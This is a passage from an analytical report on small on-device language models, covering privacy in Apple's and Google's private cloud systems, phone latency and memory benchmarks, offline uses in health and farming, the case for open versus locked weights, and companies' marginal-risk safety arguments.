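The results are reassuring, but they do not show that the models contain no personal data. The smallest Gemma 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, enough for 20 billion passages of 100 tokens, so a rate of just under 0.1% would mean almost 20 million memorized passages. The test also tried to extract text only by supplying the words that come before it. Other prompts or retraining the model might recover more, and a tool that flags harmless numbers may also miss real personal details.

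### Cloud systems that hide requests from their operator

Apple and Google have built cloud systems that run larger models than a phone can and are intended to come close to the privacy of a local model. Both systems still process readable text on a server, but they are designed to prevent anyone at the company from seeing it and to delete every copy after answering.

#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

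An iPhone or Mac sends its encrypted request through a relay run by a company other than Apple. The relay can see the device's internet address but hides it from the server, and only the server can decrypt the request. The device also attaches tokens to prove that it is entitled to use the service. Apple creates these with blind signatures, which let it approve a token without seeing the token's final form, so it cannot match a token to the account that obtained it. Before sending anything, the device checks an attestation, a signed statement of what software the server is running. Apple publishes that software so that researchers can inspect it and run it on their own machines.

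The user still has to trust that the software deletes each request as Apple intended, because, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, cryptography cannot force a server to delete it. The user also has to trust that the attestation covers everything that could affect privacy, and that Apple and the relay company do not combine their records.

Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices broadly follow the published protocol, but found that the servers' checks were looser than documented. The servers accepted tokens taken from a different Mac, accepted "one-time" tokens between two and five times, and did not verify the signature on one type of token. These faults mostly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. A design choice affects privacy more directly: the tokens contain an extra value that can be used to link requests from the same device. Only the server handling a request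 should have all the data needed to do this. Apple clarified its documentation in response but did not change the protocol or the checks.

A flaw that Apple fixed in 2026 was more serious, because it affected the attestation. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), rates its severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10, and warns that an attacker with a privileged position on the network might obtain sensitive information. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, a malicious archive could place files outside its intended folder while a server was starting up and redirect the server's logs to an outside address. The attestation did not cover those files, so a modified server could look identical to a clean one.

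In the researcher's tests, the logs revealed which app made a request, the length of the prompt, and other technical details. The account does not mention the text of any prompt. The researcher worked only in Apple's test environment, and Apple paid a $150,000 bounty. The case supports Apple's decision to let outsiders examine its software, but it also shows that a valid attestation does not prove that a server is safe.

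In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises the same protections there, with Apple still approving all the software. For hardware that could expose data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent suppliers, so compromising one is not enough to expose the data. Apple also said it would phase in the full protections over the summer preview, so early users had weaker protection.

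#### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's system also hides the user's internet address and encrypts the request. Most of its servers handle the text inside enclaves, sections of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. The model itself runs on Google's own AI chips. Another server checks the answer against Google's policies before it returns to the phone, so Google can keep some automated screening without letting staff read the text.

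Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design and parts of the code. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 days of work by ten consultants. Their review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying enclave technology. Among other problems, they found that an attacker might be able to identify users from the timing of their requests, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that the traffic of many simultaneous users makes it difficult to match requests to individuals.

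The reviewers concluded that the system strongly protects users against a dishonest employee. It cannot protect them if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data, because Google designs the chips and controls the service that authorizes the servers. At the time of the review, Google published digital fingerprints of its server software and planned to let outsiders inspect more of it later, while Apple already published the software itself.

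Anderson and colleagues saw no practical way to remove this last need for trust. In principle, a server could compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, or several independent companies could each process a scrambled part of the request. Both methods work for small tasks such as creating a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. For now, someone who does not want to trust the operator at all has to run the model on hardware they control.

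## How much speed and access does a local model give?

A model on the phone avoids the delay of contacting a server, but the phone has to do the computation itself. Whether the answer arrives sooner depends mostly on the length of the prompt and the quality of the phone. The model can also work without a network, but only for people whose device can hold it.

### Where the waiting time comes from

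A request to a cloud model involves three delays. One is the network round trip, which takes perhaps a tenth of a second on a good connection and much longer on a bad one. The other two occur while the model reads the prompt (prefill) and writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). Running the model locally removes only the network delay.

A processor can work on many tokens of a prompt at once, so how fast a model reads depends mainly on how much arithmetic the processor can do per second. The model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. Writing speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the memory can supply the weights. Data-centre hardware does arithmetic and supplies weights from memory far faster than a phone does.

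### Timing Meta's example

Meta's model card *Llama-3.2-1B* gives speeds for a OnePlus 12 phone using only its main processor. The faster quantized version of the 3B model processes 89.7 prompt tokens per second and generates 19.7. Given a 64-token prompt, or about 50 words, it starts answering after 0.7 seconds. The 1B model processes 260.5 prompt tokens per second, generates 50.2, and starts answering after 0.3 seconds.

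Sixty-four tokens is enough for a question but not for Meta's own example, the assistant that summarizes the user's last ten messages. If those messages are emails, the prompt could easily reach 2,000 tokens. For a 150-token summary from the 3B model, at constant speed:

reading: 2,000 ÷ 89.7 = about 22 seconds

writing: 150 ÷ 19.7 = about 8 seconds

With the 3B model, the user would wait 22 seconds for the first word and 30 for the whole summary. The 1B model would need about 8 seconds to read the text and 3 to write the summary. Ten short chat messages, totalling perhaps 300 tokens, would take the 3B model just over 3 seconds to read and the 1B model just over 1. These are estimates, because speed varies somewhat with prompt length.

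People begin to notice a delay at about 0.2 seconds, and a delay of more than two or three seconds disrupts a conversation, according to guidelines cited in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026). In 0.2 seconds, the 3B model reads 18 tokens and the 1B model reads 52. Meta's claim that responses "can feel instantaneous" is therefore fair for a sentence or two sent to the 1B model, but not for a long email thread sent to either model.

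Writing speed matters less in a chat, because both models write faster than most people read and the user can start reading as soon as the first words appear. But an app can't send a calendar invitation until the model has written all of it.

### Gemma 4 on newer hardware

Google publishes speeds for Gemma 4 on several devices, including the Galaxy S26 Ultra, a 2026 flagship phone. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation as above.

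| Model and hardware | Reads (tokens/s) | Writes (tokens/s) | Reading 2,000 tokens | Writing 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, OnePlus 12, main processor | 260.5 | 50.2 | 7.7 s | 3.0 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B, OnePlus 12, main processor | 89.7 | 19.7 | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Gemma 4 E2B, S26 Ultra, main processor | 557 | 47 | 3.6 s | 3.2 s |
| Gemma 4 E2B, S26 Ultra, graphics processor | 3,808 | 52 | 0.5 s | 2.9 s |
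| Gemma 4 E4B, S26 Ultra, main processor | 195 | 18 | 10 s | 8.3 s |
| Gemma 4 E4B, S26 Ultra, graphics processor | 1,293 | 22 | 1.5 s | 6.8 s |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Raspberry Pi 5 | 133 | 8 | 15 s | 19 s |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Raspberry Pi 5 | 51 | 3 | 39 s | 50 s |
| Gemma 4 E4B, desktop with RTX 4090 graphics card | 7,260 | 91 | 0.3 s | 1.6 s |

Most of the speed gains are in processing prompts, and much of that improvement comes from using the phone's graphics processor. E2B processes prompts about seven times faster there than on the same phone's main processor, but it generates text only about 10% faster. Google also offers multi-token prediction, which predicts several tokens ahead. The company says this makes text generation up to 2.2 times faster on phone graphics processors.

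Google promised "near-zero latency" on both phones and the Raspberry Pi. On the S26 Ultra's graphics processor, it measured a wait of 0.3 seconds for E2B and 0.8 seconds for E4B, with a prompt that must have been about 1,000 tokens long. The waits on the Raspberry Pi were not near zero, at 7.8 seconds for E2B and 20.5 seconds for E4B. According to LiteRT Community's model card, *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*, these times exclude loading the model, and the first run may differ.

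The RTX 4090 row gives a rough idea of how fast a server could be. Although it is a consumer gaming card, the 4090 could process the 2,000-token prompt in about 0.3 seconds. With another 0.1 seconds for the network, a server with this card would start answering after 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the same model on the S26 Ultra. Cloud delays vary a lot and can be longer than this, because commercial chatbots usually run much larger models, share their hardware among many users, and may reason before answering.

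Skipping the network saves little time compared with how long a phone can take to read a prompt. In a tenth of a second, Llama 3.2 3B on the OnePlus 12 reads 9 tokens, while E2B on the S26 Ultra's graphics processor reads about 380. On the older phone, reading almost any prompt uses up the time saved, but a new flagship with a small model can match a fast server on a prompt of a few hundred tokens. The local model has a much clearer advantage when the connection is slow or keeps dropping.

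### Cheaper phones, heat and battery

In independent tests, speed depended heavily on the phone. Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran the same 0.6-billion-parameter model on the main processors of four Android phones in *Mobile AI Factory*. It wrote 72 tokens per second on a OnePlus 15, 50 on a Galaxy S23, 48 on a OnePlus 8 Pro, and 1.7 on a Redmi 9A, a budget phone. The Redmi read only 3.3 tokens per second, so the 2,000-token prompt would take it about ten minutes. Different software increased its writing speed by a factor of 3.4, to only about 6 tokens per second.

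The study also compared the phones on a 256-token prompt with a 48-token answer. The most accurate model that could finish within one second on the OnePlus 15 had 0.8 billion parameters. The Redmi took 10 seconds even with its fastest option.

A developer also cannot assume that a phone's graphics processor will speed up a model. It handled prompts 5.4 times faster than the main processor on the OnePlus 15 but 7.4 times slower on the OnePlus 8 Pro. Of the 364 combinations of phone, model and software that Li and colleagues tried, 76 did not run.

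Ehsani and colleagues tested eight models on a Galaxy S25 Ultra and found that those with up to about 3 billion parameters were fast enough for interactive use. Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters took well over 10 seconds to produce a response of at most 100 tokens. In preliminary trials, mid-range and cheap phones could not run the eight models reliably because they had too little memory and overheated.

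Even flagship phones slow down when they get hot. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write the same long essay 20 times, with one second between runs. An iPhone 16 Pro started at about 40 tokens per second, fell to around 25 by the fourth essay, and ended at 23.7, 41% slower than it began. A Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by 15%, from 12.2 to 10.4 tokens per second, but the researchers had kept its screen off and processed the prompt in small pieces to limit the heat. Partly as a result, the Galaxy took 91 seconds to process 258 tokens. The researchers attributed this delay to the software and settings rather than the chip.

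The 20 essays used 5% of the iPhone's battery and 7% of the Samsung's. That is modest for someone who asks a few questions a day, but it would add up quickly for an agent working in the background. Microsoft promised "unmetered intelligence" on PCs for this kind of use. Tummalapalli and colleagues rated the iPhone unsuitable for an agent that handles more than 20 requests an hour. Using the cloud may also drain the battery less. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Ehsani and colleagues, fetching text from a server usually used less of the device's energy than generating it locally.

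With sustained use, a phone can heat up and slow the model down, and the software can crash. *HybridInfer* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B wrote 14 to 24 tokens per second on a phone with a recent Qualcomm graphics processor when the phone was cool, and 4 to 13 when it was hot. A new session took about 4.8 seconds to produce the first word while the software started up. The software sometimes crashed under sustained load or with long prompts, even on a cool phone. The paper attributes the crashes to immature software, so updates could fix them without new hardware.

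### Memory, storage and the download

Memory is the first limit on whether a phone can run a model. The quantized Llama 3.2 3B used 3.7 GB in Meta's test on a OnePlus 12. More efficient software can reduce this. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) measured about 2.4 GB for a different 3-billion-parameter model on the same type of phone, using its dedicated AI processor. Google's developer post *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* reports that Gemma 4 E2B uses under 1.5 GB on some devices.

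A complete app may need much more memory than the model alone. *SmartRAG* (2026), a system for searching documents on a phone, used 4 to 5.5 GB with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it used 6.5 to 6.8 GB and was too slow to be practical. *An Empirical Study of On-Device Translation for Real-Time Live-Stream Chat on Mobile Devices* (2026) found that an iPhone 11 Pro did not have enough memory for even a 1-billion-parameter model.

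Ren (2026) calculated in *MAM-AI* that a medical assistant built on Gemma 4 needs a phone with at least 6 GB of memory to run the E4B model, or 4 GB to run E2B. Ren recommended 8 GB for E4B and 6 GB for E2B to leave room for other apps. The assistant also needs about 4.5 GB of free storage with E4B, or 3.5 GB with E2B.

It is uncertain how many phones meet these requirements. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), on small models for physics teaching in poorer regions, puts the memory of mainstream smartphones at 2 to 6 GB. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of small models for the Global South, gives 6 to 12 GB as typical. If the lower range is right, some mainstream phones cannot run E2B and none has the memory that Ren recommends for E4B, whereas nearly all can run E2B if the higher range is right. Neither range shows what share of people in poorer countries own a suitable phone,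 and older and cheaper phones are probably more common there than in the market as a whole. A phone with enough memory can also be slow. The OnePlus 8 Pro has 12 GB, but in Li and colleagues' tests it generated at most 4.8 tokens per second with a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

A user then has to download the model to the phone. Stegmüller's *Lokales KI-Modell* lists file sizes of 2.58 GB for E2B and 3.65 GB for E4B, and a 3.11 GB package for the Pixel 10 version of E2B. At 5 megabits per second, the 2.58 GB file would take more than an hour to download. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of adding small models to a mobile game, reports download times of 10 to 30 minutes per model during development.

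The cost of the download depends on local data prices. At an illustrative $1 per gigabyte, downloading E2B would cost $2.58, and an updated version could cost as much again. Cloud use needs far less data. A 2,000-token prompt and a 150-token answer come to about 9 kilobytes of text. Even if network overhead multiplies that by ten, the E2B download uses as much data as nearly 30,000 such requests. People with expensive data therefore gain little from a local model if they have to download it over a mobile network, but they gain more if they can use Wi-Fi or copy the files from a memory card, as Ren's assistant allows.

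### Farming, health and schools

Microsoft's example of a farmer photographing a diseased leaf was hypothetical, but Krishi Mitra is a real Indian app for farmers. In its Phi-3 launch post, Microsoft introduced agriculture as a field "where internet might not be readily accessible" and then described ITC's work on an assistant for the app. Microsoft did not say where the model ran, and its description fits a model on a cloud server as well as one on a phone. The figure of more than a million farmers refers to the app's users, not to people who had used Phi-3. Krishi Mitra is therefore evidence that a customer was interested in a small model for farming, but not that farmers used one offline.

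Ren's assistant is a much better test because it runs entirely offline. It was designed for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where connections are unreliable and mobile data is expensive. When a nurse types a question, the app searches 87 medical guideline documents stored on the device, selects three passages, and passes them to Gemma 4 E4B, which writes an answer and cites its sources. On a tablet with a flagship chip and 16 GB of memory, a full answer took a median of 43 seconds on the main processor, which the app uses by default, and 19 seconds on the graphics processor.

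Both times are within Ren's one-minute limit, but the current version is probably slower because Ren measured them before changing the instructions in a way that lengthened answers. Ren expects the cheaper devices common in the field to take about twice as long, but did not test them. The assistant also works only in English, although the setting is Swahili-speaking.

A funding delay prevented the planned trial with nurse-midwives, so nobody knows whether the assistant helps them. Ren cites two other tools that have been tested in practice. The Safe Delivery App, an offline phone reference for birth attendants, more than doubled their skill at managing heavy bleeding after birth in a randomized trial in Ethiopia. The app uses fixed text, animations and videos, not a language model. In Kenya, a language model reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of primary care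 visits, but it ran in the cloud. These results make it plausible that an offline language model could help, but they don't show that an accurate enough one would fit on clinics' devices.

*Bridging the Digital Divide* presents small models as a way to teach physics in schools with scarce resources. It finds that very few devices can generate more than 10 tokens per second with a model above 4 billion parameters. This limits most schools to the smallest models, which contain the least knowledge. The finding is about hardware speed and doesn't measure how much students learn.

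### What small models get wrong

When Microsoft launched Phi-3, it acknowledged that the models do worse on tests of factual knowledge such as TriviaQA, because a smaller model has "less capacity to retain facts". In *Tiny but mighty*, Microsoft added that small models are not designed for in-depth knowledge retrieval. This weakness matters most to someone offline, who cannot easily check an answer elsewhere.

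Ren measured the effect of size on 312 primary care cases written by Kenyan nurses. Without access to the guidelines, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the one that fits on a phone with 4 GB of memory, gave answers with some potential for harm in 26% of cases, compared with 16% for the 4-billion version and 6 to 9% for the versions with 26 billion or more. The smallest model mentioned only 27% of the key facts in the experts' answers, while the best models, at around 30 billion parameters, mentioned about 47%. Another AI model judged the answers, and no clinician has checked them, so the differences between sizes are more reliable than the exact rates.

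The 4-billion version did about as well with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones, so compression was not the cause. With the guidelines supplied, the share of key facts fell from 33% to 28%, although in individual cases a well-chosen passage made the answer much more specific. Model choice mattered more. When both models had the guidelines and the same instructions, the judge flagged 11 of the older Gemma 3n E4B's answers as dangerous and one of Gemma 4 E4B's. A second AI review considered that one a false alarm.

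Small models can also fail at tasks that require little knowledge, such as filling in the details of a tool call. *Gemma 4 E2B + LiteRT-LM 0.10.x on Mali GPU*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports tests of E2B on 14 dummy tools. The model succeeded 87 to 100% of the time when a tool needed at most one piece of information, 43 to 67% when it needed three pieces of text, and never when it needed four. A calendar invitation with a title, date, time and guest list needs four. Splitting one such tool into four simpler ones raised its success rate to 47%. These results come from one developer using one set of software, which also garbled some of the output.

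Fine-tuning can make a small model much better at a narrow task. Li and colleagues trained a 517 MB model to extract calendar events from text, which raised its score from 0.04 to 0.81 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger cloud model, scored 0.63 when given five examples and no time to reason. The small model's score may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same test items to guide its training. But on new test items, their small models beat both Claude Sonnet 5 and another large model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on five of ten tasks and matched them on three. In most of the ten tasks, such as detecting spam, correcting grammar and summarizing dialogue, the model works on text it is given, so it needs much less stored knowledge than it would to answer a nurse's question about treatment.

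## Do these benefits require open weights?

As an argument for open release, the on-device rationale has these steps:

1. People benefit from language models that keep their data private, answer quickly and work without a network.
2. To get these benefits, people need models that run on their own devices.
3. Therefore, companies should publish the weights of small models for anyone to download.

Both premises are roughly true, within the limits on privacy and speed described above. Private cloud systems come close on privacy but cannot work offline. However, the premises only support the conclusion that companies should supply models that run on devices. The argument for open weights needs a further premise, which companies seldom give in their launch posts.

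A model can run on people's devices without open weights, because a company can ship locked weights inside a phone, browser or operating system. The argument for open release could instead rest on a weaker claim, that open weights bring the benefits to more people or add benefits that a locked model lacks. Whether that is true depends on what people do with open models. One could also argue that locked weights leak anyway, so a company that has put a model on people's devices loses little by publishing the weights.

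### Locked models that run on devices

When Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, it already had a locked model for phones, Gemini Nano. It had 1.8 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the smaller Gemma, as Kahn noted. By April 2026, Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices, according to Google.

Google also supplies Gemini Nano with its Chrome browser, which by default downloads the model to desktop computers as a file of several gigabytes. Some users who found the file thought it was a virus or spyware. Google told the news site Android Authority that the model provides scam detection and other features "without sending your data to the cloud" (*Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026).

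Apple's model is an even clearer counterexample, because Apple promises all the benefits in the first premise. In June 2025 it began letting other companies' apps use the 3-billion-parameter model built into its operating systems. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, called the model "powerful, fast, built with privacy, and available even when users are offline" (MacRumors, *Apple Announces Foundation Models Framework for Developers to Leverage AI*, 2025). Health, fitness and education apps already use it without paying per request, and Cult of Mac reports that workout logs and journal entries stay on the device.

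Apple's users do not seem to give up much quality either. In Apple's own human evaluations (Apple, 2025), its model did better than Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model of similar size, and was competitive with Gemma 3 4B in English.

The French company Mistral made the same case for Ministral 3B, a model it neither published nor built into a product. It introduced Ministral 3B and 8B for phones and laptops on 16 October 2024, saying that customers wanted "local, privacy-first inference" for uses such as translation and assistants that work offline, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Ministral 3B and 8B AI computing models for phones* (2024). The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Ministral 8B* reported that Mistral published weights only for the 8B model, and only for research. A company that wanted to use either model commercially on its own hardware needed a licence from Mistral.

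Everyone else could use Ministral 3B only through the cloud, for $0.04 per million tokens. That meant sending their data to a server, which is what local inference is supposed to avoid. In *Un Ministral, des Ministraux*, Willison (2024) found it hard to get excited about on-device models with such licences when Meta's Llama 3.2 was available.

Fourteen months later, Mistral released a successor, Ministral 3, in sizes of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) recommends these models for "edge and local use cases". Mistral had recommended the earlier models for similar uses, but this time anyone could download all three sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. Since Mistral promoted both 3B models for use on devices but published the weights of only one, on-device use alone cannot explain why it published them.

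### One model, released both ways

Google supplies nearly the same model in open and locked form. It built Gemini Nano 4, the new generation of its locked model, on the two smallest Gemma 4 models. Nano 4 Fast comes from Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full from E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Google says it optimized Nano 4 for performance and quality on Android, so the locked and open versions may not behave identically.

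The first phones to support Nano 4 were Google's four Pixel 11 models and three new Samsung foldables, according to *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026). In November, Google began adding a Pixel 11 setting that lets developers try a preview of the model, according to *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開* (石井, 2026).

Suppose an app on a Pixel 11 summarizes the owner's messages. The app could call Nano 4 or come with its own copy of Gemma 4 E2B. Either way, the messages can stay on the phone, the summary works offline, and the wait should be similar. The locked model, Nano 4, has a practical advantage because Android can keep one copy for all apps to share. If five apps each stored a 2.58 GB copy of E2B, the copies would take up about 13 GB.

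The open version matters more to people whose phones do not support Google's built-in system. Chou and Chang suggest that developers with such phones try Gemma 4 in AI Edge Gallery, a free Google app that runs models locally. In this pair of releases, openness therefore makes little difference to privacy or speed on a supported phone, but it allows many other devices to run the model.

### What open weights add

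#### More devices and developers

Some phones have no built-in model but enough memory to run Gemma 4 E2B, and their owners benefit directly from the open release. Google says it designed Gemma 4 for hardware that includes "billions of Android devices". Even if that means only two billion, the 140 million devices with Gemini Nano are about 7% of them. Apple's model works only on Apple devices that support its AI features. Some of the remaining phones can't run the open models either, since AI Edge Gallery needs 6 GB of memory for E2B and 8 GB for E4B, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*.

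Outside developers can also adapt an open model to hardware or software that its maker does not support. Without needing Google's permission, one developer made *Gemma 4 E2B-it WebGPU W4* by removing the parts of E2B that handle images and sound and converting the rest to run in a web browser with the developer's own software.

#### Fine-tuning

A locked model can allow some customization. Apple lets developers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves without altering the original weights. But they must retrain it each time Apple updates the model. With open weights, a developer can change any part of the model and keep building on the same version for as long as they like.

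Fine-tuning matters most for small models, which often do poorly on a task, such as extracting calendar events, until someone trains them for it. An adapter might provide some of the same gain, so not all of the benefit depends on open weights.

Developers use this freedom, though not always for phones. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410* lists 387 fine-tuned versions of the model, despite its research-only licence. According to the card, running the model on a single graphics processor takes 24 GB of memory, so many of those versions probably run on servers or powerful desktops. Google cites a Bulgarian-language model and a Yale project on cancer therapies as uses of Gemma, but does not say that either runs on a phone.

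#### Independence and continued use

The maker of a locked model decides which version people run. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano whenever the browser starts and removes the model if the computer runs low on resources. Automatic updates are convenient and can fix faults, but they can break an app whose developer wrote and tested its prompts with an earlier version.

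A maker can also stop supporting a model. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3B* lists the 2024 model as deprecated from 2 December 2025, the day its open successor came out, and recommends the successor for new projects. A deprecated model can remain available, but apps that use it through Mistral's cloud depend on Mistral to keep it running. People who download the successor can use it as long as they have hardware and software that can run it.

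This independence has limits. Very few users could train a replacement, so most still rely on Google, Mistral or another company for better models. But if several companies publish weights, a developer can switch from one model to another without waiting for a phone maker to do so.

#### Outside inspection

Researchers can test a locked model by giving it prompts, but with open weights they can also study the calculations inside it. For example, *drowse browser downloads*, by the developer logitsml, offers tools for inspecting the internals of Gemma 3 1B and 4B in a browser. This is a small project, and it does not show that inspection has improved any phone app.

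Inspecting the weights also does little to confirm that an app is private, because any leak would come from the software around the model. Researchers can check at least some of that software even when the model is locked, as Dittmar and colleagues did with Apple's.

Only the first of these additions, reaching more devices, depends much on the model being small. The others are good reasons for open weights in general. A hospital with its own servers could also fine-tune a large open model, inspect it and keep using it after its maker stopped supporting it.

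### Evidence of use on devices

People run open models on their phones, but it is hard to tell how many. The Decoder reported that after Gemma 4 came out, AI Edge Gallery rose to fourth place among the most-downloaded free productivity apps in the iOS App Store, behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. A high rank shows a burst of interest, but many people may have tried the app once and deleted it.

There is also some evidence from developers. *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on running models securely on phones, names Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma as suited to mobile use and reports, without giving a count, that developers are increasingly building on-device models into their apps. Ren's medical assistant for Zanzibar, built on Gemma 4, is a more specific example, but it has not yet had a field trial.

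Gemini Nano is available on 140 million devices, far more than anyone has documented for an open model on phones, but many of those devices' owners may never use it.

### Locked weights can be copied

Locking a model may protect it less than it seems to, because every device that runs the model has to store its weights. In mid-2024, for example, someone publicly uploaded a 1.78 GB file presented as the weights of Google's Gemini Nano.

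Older kinds of on-device models have often been easy to copy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all. The researchers also obtained models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, using methods they considered unsophisticated. Most of the models did narrow jobs such as recognizing faces or bank cards, so the percentages may not apply to today's language models, which come from companies with more to spend on security.

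Protection has improved since then but is still incomplete. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that about half of the proposed defences aimed to prevent model theft. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing defences are partial and costly, and that researchers have mostly studied image models.

One promising defence, *TZ-LLM* (Huang et al., 2025), runs a language model in a protected part of the phone's processor. The paper reports that this lengthens the wait for the first word by 5 to 28% and slows the rest of the answer by 1 to 5%. Many users would accept those delays, but phone makers have not widely adopted a standard system of this kind.

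These findings weaken the case for locking the weights. If a skilled person can copy them from a phone, publishing them adds less risk than it would for a model that has never left the company's servers. Secrecy has even less benefit for Gemini Nano 4, because Google has already published the models it is based on.

But a leak lacks some of the benefits of an open release. A copied file comes without a licence, so a hospital or software company cannot safely build a product on it. It also tends to lack documentation and support, and far fewer people are likely to find it. The page with the Gemini Nano file had 19 likes, while people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times. The maker of a locked model can still update or remove it on most users' devices, even if a few people keep copies.

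The possibility of copying suggests that a developer may give up less by releasing weights openly than it seems, but it doesn't show that private, offline use requires open release. The risk of copying also gives a company that wants to keep a model's weights secret a reason not to put the model on phones at all.

### What the companies gain

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, told Kahn in 2024 that developers often combined open and proprietary models, using the more expensive proprietary ones only when they needed the extra capabilities. Running both kinds, along with an app's data, is easier on one cloud platform. Google hoped that offering both would attract more customers to its cloud platform.

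Google made a similar pitch with Gemma 4. In the launch post, it called local use ideal for working offline and recommended Google Cloud to developers who needed more computing power. It also said it had worked closely with the chip companies Qualcomm and MediaTek on the models meant for phones. Both Google and the chipmakers benefit if a popular Google model runs well on more phones that use those companies' processors.

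Mistral used its open release in December 2025 to advertise a paid service that trains custom models for organizations. It also promoted its partnership with Nvidia, which had helped prepare the Ministral models for PCs, laptops and robots. Meta protected its commercial position more directly with an earlier open model, Llama 2. Kahn reported that the model's licence kept Meta's largest competitors from using it.

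Companies also have commercial reasons to lock a model. An analyst named Chandrasekaran told TechTarget that once a model is open, other companies can host it and undercut its maker's prices. This may help explain why Mistral initially sold licences for its small models. Google and Apple may have another reason, since people may buy a newer phone to get a model that runs only on recent ones.

Running on the device has real benefits for users, but it cannot explain why Google published Gemma 4 and locked Gemini Nano 4, because both models run on the device. Commercial interests can explain it, since the open model attracts developers, and the apps they write for it will also work on phones that come with the locked one.

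## Why did the companies say the weights were safe to publish?

Commercial interests help explain why the companies published small models, but the companies also had to argue that it was safe to let anyone have the weights. They gave three main reasons: more powerful models were already available, so another small one would add little risk; small models were too weak to help much with the most serious harms; and the companies had tested the models and trained them to refuse harmful requests. None of these reasons depends on privacy, speed or offline use, so they would apply equally to a small model that nobody ran on a phone.

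### "A negligible effect"

Google made the marginal-risk argument for three generations of Gemma. The first technical report, *Gemma*, pointed to "larger systems accessible within the existing ecosystem" and concluded that the release would have a negligible effect on overall AI risk. *Gemma 2* and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeated the conclusion, this time citing the number of larger open models. Microsoft made the same argument for Phi-3 in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues, 2024), writing that the release had no "meaningful impact on marginal risk" because larger models and other open information were available.

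The argument compares the world in which a company publishes a model with the world in which it doesn't:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If a free 70-billion-parameter model already writes better scam emails than Gemma 2B, a criminal gains almost nothing from using Gemma. Google can therefore argue that releasing Gemma adds almost no risk without claiming that Gemma is harmless.

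The first report's phrase "larger systems accessible" includes chatbots on a provider's servers, where the provider can block a request or ban the account. A criminal banned from a chatbot gains something from a model that nobody can take away. Google later changed the wording to compare Gemma 2 and 3 only with other open models, which made the argument much stronger.

However, Google did not measure the difference in any of the three reports. In *Gemma 2*, it compared the model's dangerous capabilities with those of three closed Gemini models and an earlier Gemma model for coding, but not with those of any larger open model. In the first report, it acknowledged that the harms from open models were "not yet well defined" and that there was no established framework for evaluating them. It is therefore unclear how Google could be confident that the effect was negligible.

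The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* compares the largest Gemma 3 with other open models on general quality, using Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. In preliminary results, Gemma 3 27B scored 1338, above DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, at 1318, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, at 1269. Of the open models in the table, several of them larger, only DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 1363. These votes do not refute Google's claim, because they measure how much people like a chatbot's answers, not how well it could help with an attack. The claim is also much easier to defend for the sizes that fit on a phone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the 1B model scored 14.7 and the 4B model 43.6, compared with 67.5 for the 27B.

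#### Are larger models a substitute?

The marginal-risk argument assumes that someone with harmful aims could just as easily use a larger model. This conflicts with the on-device rationale, which assumes that larger models are often a poor substitute because they need a server or an expensive computer. If a small model's privacy, low cost and offline use are valuable to a nurse or a farmer, they may also be valuable to a stalker or a scammer.

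This tension is fairly weak for the most serious harms. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs a capable model far more than a portable one, and can rent a computer to run a large open model privately. The tension is stronger for harms that take little skill, such as harassment or sending scam messages in bulk, because a small model may be good enough for them and costs little to run.

#### Each release joins the baseline

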